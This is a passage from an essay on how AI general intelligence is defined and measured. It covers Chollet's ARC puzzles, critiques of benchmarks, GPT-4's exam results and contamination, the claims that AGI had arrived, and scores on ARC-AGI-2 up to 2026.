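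Within that range, a system is intelligent to the extent that it turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, its score on one task is

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks. The full version also averages over the different courses of training that the system might go through, and those that end in failure add nothing.

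The last three quantities are defined by program length, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and each is relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the untrained system already supplies. Experience is the amount of relevant new information that the system receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that a programmer would still have to write, given the untrained system and the shortest program that fits the training examples perfectly. If the program that fits the training examples also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and so is the score, however well the system performs.

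Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both points is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right.

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the whole formula. They reach the same skill at a task, so an ordinary test of skill would rate them equal. The task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both systems start with a tenth of the solution built in. The first learns from each example the first time and needs experience worth 0.9 of the solution. The second keeps forgetting, so its experience adds up to 2.9. With value and skill set at 1, the first scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 2.9) = 0.2.

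Legg and Hutter considered including efficiency in their definition but decided against it. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But that example is about efficient use of hardware, whereas Chollet is concerned with efficient use of information. A student who masters calculus in a week seems brighter than one who needs a year. Legg and Hutter's own measure partly reflects this, since a slow learner misses rewards while learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes the position, probably a sensible one, that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but the everyday notion of intelligence is too broad to reduce to it.

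### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Υ, so he used it as a guide to designing a test. He argued that developers should not know the tasks in advance or be able to generate unlimited practice material, and that the test should state what knowledge it assumes.

The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Chollet published 400 for practice and 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and then a new "before" grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid, choosing its size and getting every cell right, in at most three attempts. Grids have up to 30 rows and columns and use ten colours.

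The puzzles assume only what Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, treats as innate. This includes expecting objects to hold together and to affect one another by contact, expecting some things to pursue goals, and having a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. No puzzle requires language, or even knowing what an arrow means.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a smaller, invented version, in which R is a red cell, B a blue one and a dot an empty one:

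```
                   Before             After

Demonstration 1    R . . . B          . . . R B

Demonstration 2    . B .              . B .
                   . . .              . R .
                   . . .              . . .
                   . R .              . . .

Test               B . . . . R        ?
```

In both demonstrations, red moves straight towards blue and stops beside it. The first alone would also fit a rule that red always moves three cells to the right, but in the second red moves two cells up. Moving red towards blue until they touch gives the answer "B R . . . .", a move of four cells to the left that appears in neither demonstration. Most people would see this at once, because they already think in terms of objects and contact. A program that had recorded only distances and directions would have no basis for this answer.

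*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a later version of the benchmark, puts the average human solving time for the original puzzles at about 30 seconds. Chollet's own evidence that people could solve them was thin, because it came from three people with high IQs who had, between them, solved every one. *H-ARC* (2024) reported a test of 1,729 online workers, who each received five puzzles. On average, they solved 76.2% of the practice puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. In each set, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

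Chollet acknowledged weaknesses in ARC. He had not measured the generalisation difficulty of any puzzle, and the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. His own guidelines require evidence that success on a test predicts success at something else, and nobody had shown this for ARC. He expected that a machine with human-level scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called such claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Allen Newell's earlier hopes for chess.

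The test also does not fully match the definition. An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it is itself a measure of skill. The puzzles limit what a solver can learn during the test, but the score does not account for the solver's built-in knowledge, earlier training or computing costs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. According to *PotARCin* (2026), AI systems have now nearly saturated the original puzzles, but a correct grid does not establish that a system has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases.

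### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) asked what a list of tasks can represent, whereas Chollet had asked what went into a score. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The rooms follow no system, with one for things that can tickle you and another for carrots. At the end, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

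Raji and colleagues examined the claim that some benchmarks measure general ability in vision or language, which is more modest than a claim about AGI. A dataset that cannot support the modest claim can hardly support one about intelligence as a whole.

They trace the problem to a change in how researchers use benchmarks. In the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA and researchers at IBM promoted a method in which competitors train on the same public data and a referee scores their systems. They applied it to practical jobs such as transcribing speech and translating text, for which one can check whether the test resembles the job. Later researchers used the same method to test "general" abilities that don't correspond to any particular job.

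The first case study is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose, and range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Searching for pictures in Hindi would have produced quite different images of a wedding or of spices.

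The second is GLUE, the collection of language tasks that models passed within about a year. Its makers gathered 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, and dropped tasks mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Four of the tasks that remained involved inference from one text to another. None of the remaining tasks tested pragmatics, the study of how context affects what a speaker means, and all were in English.

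Raji and colleagues accept that such a collection can show whether a model does well across the tasks in it, but they object to what people infer from the score. When DeBERTa passed the human baseline on GLUE's successor in 2021, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI", despite its own researchers' caveats. Averaging scores adds to the problem, because the same percentage can mean different things on different tasks. Kiri Wagstaff had pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat.

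"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (2021) argues that adding tasks would not make a benchmark a measure of general intelligence, because "there is no dataset that will be able to capture the full complexity". It recommends using benchmarks for specific, well-defined jobs. To study broader abilities, it suggests testing systems with purpose-built items, analysing their errors, and removing components to see what each contributes.

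The evidence for arbitrary selection is strong, but it does not show that no finite dataset could measure a general ability. A poll of a thousand people can represent a country of millions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, defends benchmarks on similar grounds, arguing that testers use a representative set because nobody can try a system on every possible input. People took a high ImageNet score as evidence that a model would cope with other images too, though few of them cared about ImageNet's particular categories. Nguyen adds that the model must not have trained on the test data and must have learned the intended concept. Some image classifiers failed the second condition, recognising cows much more readily on grass than on a beach.

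Polls, though, work because the pollster knows roughly who belongs to the population and can sample it at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require understanding language, let alone intelligence. Without one, it is hard to say how representative GLUE was, and adding tasks would not settle the question. This seems to be the sound part of the museum analogy.

### How common the problem is

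Two case studies cannot show whether benchmarks in general have these faults. Bean and colleagues come closer with a review of 445 papers. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed papers that did not fit, such as those that tested no language model or required audio. This left 522, which 29 specialists checked by hand to select the final 445.

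A specialist answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark claimed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its makers concluded. Some of the results were:

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
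| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used only whatever data was readily available | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely shared definition. Random sampling, which would best address the criticism from Raji and colleagues, was rare. Borrowed questions can also distort a test without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from its questions would not predict how well models handle larger numbers.

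The figures are approximate. On a sample of 50 papers, the automatic screening scored 84% on a measure that penalizes both wrongly dropping and wrongly keeping papers. Most papers had only one main reviewer. For the 46 that reviewers coded twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 53.4% covers any evidence the makers offered, good or bad.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their search of conference proceedings missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review. This limit matters more for AGI, and the missed benchmarks may be better or worse than the ones they read.

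### Does ARC escape the objection?

ARC meets some of the demands that Raji and colleagues made two years after Chollet published it. They expected designers of a test of general ability to choose its tasks by reference to a theory. Chollet did this, and he listed his assumptions, which addresses their complaint that the assumptions behind benchmarks are hidden. The private puzzles also make it harder to score well by preparing for particular questions.

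ARC still tests only one kind of task, puzzles made of coloured grids. Chollet says that the set of possible puzzles has no formal definition, so his thousand cannot be a random sample of it. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition of intelligence tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Keeping some puzzles private prevents developers from practising on them, but once the format is well known, developers can produce thousands of similar puzzles and train on those. Their systems would then gain skill at ARC without gaining general intelligence, as Chollet described for chess and video games.

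ARC largely avoids the charge of arbitrary selection but not of narrowness. A good score on unfamiliar puzzles is decent evidence that a system can infer a rule from a few examples. Concluding that the system has general intelligence would also require the evidence of validity that Chollet said was missing.

### Intelligence tests for people

Human intelligence tests also use a limited sample of tasks, and they work fairly well. The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern one in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and the results predicted how well children did at school. Legg and Hutter report that modern tests give stable scores, predict academic performance, and all measure approximately the same thing. None of these tests covers every possible task, so the argument that a finite set of tasks cannot measure general ability is too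 strong when applied to people.

Intelligence tests work for people because someone who does well on one kind of problem tends to do well on others, so a tester can infer a good deal from a small sample. Chollet compares this to physical fitness, where people who run fast also tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups. The same inference fails for a motorcycle, which would win a sprint but cannot swim. Similarly, the memory and arithmetic tasks in some intelligence tests are trivial for a computer, and its success on them is almost no evidence of what else it can do.

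In arguing for ARC, Chollet notes that people's scores on similar tests predict their success across cognitive tasks. But by his own reasoning about chess, this relationship may not hold for machines, which might solve the puzzles without having the abilities that accompany that skill in people.

People who take the same test have had roughly comparable chances to learn what is in it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that a score reflects both a test-taker's capacity and its exposure to the material. A language model may fail because its training data didn't cover the subject, or pass because the data included the answers. They consider this an incurable defect of all tests of current performance. That goes too far, because new and secret questions reduce the problem, though they don't remove the advantage of having practised on similar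 ones.

Testers therefore have to find out by experiment whether sampling works for machines. They could give many systems varied tasks, then check whether scores on different tasks correlate and whether those scores predict performance on work that nobody had prepared the systems for. They would have to repeat these checks for new kinds of system, because a pattern in one kind might not hold in another.

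Psychologists' experience also suggests that such a set should include more than visual puzzles. ARC resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test in which people complete patterns of shapes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes advice from research on human testing not to rely on Raven's alone for a valid estimate of general intelligence, and cites a theory that calls for verbal and numerical problems as well as visual ones. If visual puzzles are too narrow a sample for people, whose abilities are known to be correlated, they are unlikely to be enough for machines.

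## 2023 to 2025: GPT-4, o3 and the first declarations that AGI had arrived

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and published its scores on several dozen exams written for people. The best-known result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, enough to pass in any of those states. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed this score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

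GPT-4's other marks were uneven in a way that would be odd in a person. It reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools, but about the 54th on the writing part. On the Advanced Placement exams taken by American high-school students, it got the top grade of 5 in biology and a 2 in English literature. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was below the 5th percentile. OpenAI did not call the model AGI. It said GPT-4 performed at a human level on various professional and academic benchmarks but was less capable than people in many real-world situations.

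Eric Martínez re-examined the bar exam figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The 90th percentile seemed to come from people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, so they scored lower than candidates in general. Martínez estimated where the same 298 would fall in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
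|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, so which row matters depends on the claim. The third row shows whether GPT-4 does as well as a typical new candidate. The fourth shows whether it matches lawyers, and there it is about average overall and poor on the essays, which are probably the closest part of the exam to a lawyer's work. Martínez also found faults in how the essays were marked, so even the score of 298 is uncertain.

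OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for stretches of text from each exam question. It then rescored GPT-4 without those it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. This method misses questions that appear in the training data in different words. The programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest Codeforces problems and found that it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, cited his result in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) and added that even an uncontaminated score would be weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could do legal work, because a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions.

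### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Later that month, Sébastien Bubeck, Varun Chandrasekaran, Ronen Eldan and colleagues at Microsoft made the much stronger claim in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI. They took their idea of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience.

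Bubeck and colleagues mostly avoided standard benchmarks, because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training and the researchers had no access to the full training data. Instead, they made up unusual tasks and judged the answers themselves. In one, they asked for a picture of a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for drawing diagrams. GPT-4 produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. To test whether it had copied existing code, they removed the horn from the drawing and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place. In another task, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top.

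"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported failures. When GPT-4 had to evaluate expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 without writing out the steps, using numbers from 0 to 9, it was right only 58% of the time. When told to write out the steps, it was right every time, even with numbers up to 40. The researchers thought it lacked long-term memory, could not keep learning after training, and was poor at tasks that require planning.

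Critics objected mainly to the method. Bubeck and colleagues admitted in their introduction that it was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. They had tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released, so nobody else could repeat the experiments exactly. Most of the demonstrations had no human baseline, and readers could not tell how many other prompts the group had tried. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building GPT-4 into its products. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

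The informal approach had one advantage. Chollet had argued in 2019 that a test of intelligence should use tasks the developer did not prepare for, and drawing a unicorn in TikZ meets that standard better than a bar exam does. However, a single success can show that a model is able to do something surprising but not how often it succeeds, which a claim about general intelligence depends on.

### "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here"

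That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, its former director of research, dropped the qualification "incomplete". Their essay in the magazine Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), argued that the leading language models were already AGI and that people would later see them as its first examples. They compared the models to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but was already a general-purpose computer because people could program it to do many kinds of calculation.

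The argument depends on the difference between general and narrow AI. A narrow system, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, does one predetermined task. The essay lists five ways in which the new models were general: they could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, work in many languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the last was especially important because it let the models do things their makers had never considered.

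They gave four reasons why others refused to call this AGI: a healthy scepticism about metrics, commitment to other theories of AI, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the first is a reason to think the claim is false. The other three explain why people might resist it even if it were true, much like the prejudice Turing expected.

No benchmark score could have settled whether Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right, because their essay set no pass mark. If generality alone is enough, a system that does a thousand different things badly is an AGI. They would presumably want some minimum level of competence, but they did not say what it was.

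### Google DeepMind's levels

A month later researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that made performance explicit. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Noah Fiedel and colleagues, who included Shane Legg, sorts systems by breadth as well as performance. A system is either narrow or general, and has one of six levels of performance:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
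|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator | online workers doing tasks for a computer |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
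| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a tester would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought the chatbots of 2023 had already reached the "competent" level on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but were still at the "emerging" level on most.

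"Levels of AGI" discussed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim and answered that generality has to come with a measure of performance. The paper considered its second general level, "Competent AGI", closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and held that no public system had reached it. Both sides could be partly right under the paper's grid, because ChatGPT was in the general column, unlike any chess computer, but near the bottom of it.

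The scheme is clearer than a yes-or-no question, but it is not a test, because Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks to include or how many count as "most". They acknowledged that classifying a system unambiguously would require a standard benchmark. They left that benchmark for others to develop and thought new tasks should continually be added to it. They placed ChatGPT at level 1 by judgment, and someone with a different list of tasks could have put it at level 2.

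### o3 and the 85% mark

Chollet's ARC puzzles resisted language models for longer than most benchmarks. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Then, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 unpublished puzzles, at two settings that OpenAI chose:

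| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much computing as the first and roughly halved the number of failures. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

The costs are rough estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model produced by the price of another model. At the first setting, 33.5 million tokens at $80 per million come to $2,680, or about $26 for each of the 100 puzzles. An earlier estimate used a more expensive model's price, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives $200 and $20,000 a puzzle. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison) gives a still earlier figure for another run, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, which ARC Prize later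 raised tenfold. These prices affect any claim about o3's efficiency, though not its score.

The ARC Prize competition offered its main prize for a score of 85%. o3 passed that mark with the higher of its scores but did not win, because the prize required an efficient, open-source system and o3 was neither. Only the 75.7% run stayed within the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's separate public leaderboard.

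Whether the score was better than people's again depended on which people were tested. It was higher than the 64.2% that online workers averaged on the harder public puzzles in the *H-ARC* study, but lower than the 97% and 98% that two people got on the contest's private puzzles.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those puzzles for practice. But under his definition of intelligence, practice counts against a system, and nobody measured how much it had helped o3. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. The whole drop can't be attributed to training, because the released version was also a different model, tuned for chat and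 run with less computing power.

### Why Chollet said no

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3, unlike earlier language models, could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. In his account, a model like GPT-4 stores millions of small programs and fetches the one that fits the prompt. OpenAI had not told him how o3 worked, but he guessed that it puts together a new program for each puzzle by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, with another model rating how promising each one is.

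He also denied that o3 was AGI, for three reasons. Passing ARC was never meant to prove AGI, a point he said ARC Prize had repeated "dozens of times" that year. The model still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public set even at the expensive setting. Early trials also suggested that it would score under 30% on a new version of the test, where a smart person would score over 95% without training.

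Was Chollet moving the goalposts? His first reason is mostly fair, since in 2019 he had already called it "highly speculative" to say what a machine with human-level scores on ARC could do. But the name ARC-AGI suggested a stronger claim, and ARC Prize described its mission as being "a North Star towards AGI". Chollet did not say whether, after o3, he still expected such a machine to learn a wide range of human tasks easily. He mostly revised his view of the technology. He had long doubted that larger language models would learn to handle novelty, and he responded to the new evidence by treating o3 as a different kind of system. That may well be correct, but it also meant he did not have to say he had been wrong.

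His third reason is the weakest by itself. Anyone can write a harder test, and a low score on one does not show that a machine lacks general intelligence. The reason is persuasive only if ordinary people find the new puzzles easy.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet and colleagues began work on the second version in late 2021, three years before o3, and ARC Prize released it in March 2025. They had found several faults in the original:

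- The best entry in the first contest, in 2020, solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but at least one entry had solved 49% of them, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs.
- Four contests had used the same 100 private puzzles and given entrants about 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed a little about the hidden puzzles.
- There was no official human baseline for the private puzzles.
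- People with strong reasoning skills could solve almost all the puzzles, so the test could not tell them apart.

The new version kept the coloured grids and the few demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues removed every evaluation puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved, and wrote new ones that combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the last, or the rule changes with the context. In an invented example based on the earlier puzzle in which red moves towards blue, red would move towards blue if the grid has a green border and away from blue otherwise. In a launch statement quoted by Willison (2025), ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt said that other benchmarks tested "PhD++" skills, while this one used tasks that are fairly easy for people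 but not for AI.

To check this, ARC Prize paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles on computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each correct answer. A puzzle went into the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. People spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each puzzle, whether or not they solved it. How well they did had no clear relation to their occupation or their experience with mathematics or programming.

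The human score of 100% often given in news reports means only that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of as many as ten who tried it. The Decoder, for instance, wrote that a human panel solved every task at about $17 per task. On the puzzles in the final version, 66% of individual attempts at a test grid succeeded. A machine scoring 70% would trail the panel by 30 points but still do better than the average participant. Chollet's forecast of over 95% for a smart person may be right, but the published results do not include individual scores that would confirm it.

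The gap between people and machines was also partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the puzzles. It dropped those that no pair of testers could solve and those that early programs had solved, and its paper *ARC-AGI-2* says that ARC Prize designed new ones after studying where reasoning models failed. People will do well on a set chosen this way, and current machines will do badly. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, and it supports Chollet's claim that puzzles easy for people but hard for machines still existed, but it does not show how far machines were behind people on the whole range of puzzles that somebody might write.

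### From zero to 95.8%

The first scores were close to zero. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The released o3 reached 2.9%, far below the 30% that Chollet had given as a likely ceiling for the preview. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. Scores then rose quickly:

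| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 2.9% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% |

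The 2026 scores for commercial models come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The contest scores come from a separate set of 120 private puzzles of matched difficulty. Contest entries run on a small computing budget and without internet access, which rules out commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the winner spent about $0.20 a puzzle.

Part of the rise came from better harnesses. ARC Prize (2025) describes that year's main technique as a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a rule, checks it against the demonstrations, and revises it until it fits. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone, at $0.81 a puzzle, and 54% in a refinement loop built by the company Poetiq, at about $31 a puzzle.

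Training on ARC material probably contributed as well. ARC Prize gives models the test grids as numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material in training, but could not tell whether Google had intended this or how much the material had helped.

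On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced the results of its last contest with ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, led by Chen with 91.25%. The main prize had earlier required passing 85%, but the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised it to the top score, whatever that was, and offered a separate bonus for reaching 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

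*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model each write and test programs that might turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. The whole run took twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices in design and training rather than one decisive idea.

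Much narrower systems scored higher than one might expect. Faisal mentions a model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with 176 billion in Frieder's model. The smaller model beat Gemini 3 Pro's unaided 31%, although Gemini could also translate, write code and discuss law, so the score cannot be a measure of breadth. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a search program that got 13.33% on the public puzzles without a neural network and cost a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

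### Who declared AGI, and on what grounds

OpenAI as a company did not declare AGI over GPT-4 or o3. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about hype on social media and wrote of AGI, "nor have we built it". One of its engineers, Vahid Kazemi, had written in December 2024, two weeks before the o3 preview, that OpenAI had already achieved AGI because its models were "better than most humans at most tasks". People connected with Google also disagreed with one another, as the essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig and the paper by Morris and colleagues show.

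The economist Tyler Cowen made one of the plainest declarations by an outsider, writing on the day OpenAI released o3, "I think it is AGI, seriously." The released version scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, but Cowen dismissed benchmarks and relied on his experience of asking it many questions. *OpenAI's o3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, had said in December that o3 was "effectively solving" the ARC challenge, a claim only about the puzzles. A 2024 lawsuit also called GPT-4 an AGI, but as part of a dispute over OpenAI's obligations.

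| Who | Position | Verdict | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | researchers at OpenAI's investor | early, incomplete AGI | informal tasks |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | one current and one former Google executive | AGI exists | breadth of ability |
| Morris and colleagues | researchers at a developer | "Emerging" AGI only | breadth and performance |
| Kazemi | engineer at OpenAI | AGI achieved | comparison with most people |
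| Cowen | outside economist | AGI | personal use |
| Chollet | test maker | not AGI | easy tasks that o3 failed |

None of the people who declared that AGI had arrived argued that a model was AGI because it had passed a particular benchmark. The chess matches were different, because Simon and others had named the test decades ahead. A better benchmark would therefore not have stopped these declarations, although it might have made them easier to dispute.

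The verdicts do not divide neatly by financial interest either. Microsoft's researchers had a commercial reason to be impressed, but so did Google DeepMind's, who were cautious. Cowen had no model to sell. Chollet had interests too, since ARC Prize exists to build tests that machines fail, and in January 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded Ndea, a laboratory pursuing AGI by a different method. His denial deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's claim. It holds up fairly well, because others could prove him wrong by his own criterion for AGI, which is that no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize had already introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, by the time machines had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2.

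## 2023 to 2026: how AI developers came to write, pay for and select the tests

When OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, it announced striking scores on the ARC puzzles, which people outside the company had written, and on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid for. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know that OpenAI was funding them. FrontierMath became the best-known of many cases in which a developer was involved in a test.

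### Who writes the tests

Among the tests that developers advertise, more of the authors now come from industry than from universities. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, read the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They recorded every benchmark mentioned, 231 in all, and looked up where the authors worked:

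| Authors' affiliation | All 231 benchmarks | Benchmarks published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Nonprofit | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Other or not stated | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Independent | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Industry's share was 52.3% for the benchmarks that American and European developers used, and 64.5% for those published in 2025. In 36 cases, about one benchmark in six, a developer reported its model's score on a test that the developer had wholly or partly made. Ten of the 36 were OpenAI's.

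The table counts people, so a paper with fifty authors counts as much as ten papers with five each. "Industry" includes companies that don't build models. The apparent rise in industry's share is also uncertain, because the sample includes only those older benchmarks that developers still mentioned in 2025. Authors' employers do not always pay for the work, so a count like this would not show OpenAI's part in FrontierMath.

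Bean and colleagues, by contrast, reviewed 445 benchmark papers and counted 230 with only academic authors, 33 with only industry authors, and 186 with both. Their review covered papers at scientific conferences, while Baack and colleagues covered tests that developers chose to publicize. Academics probably write a larger share of all benchmarks than of the famous ones.

### Why developers do the work

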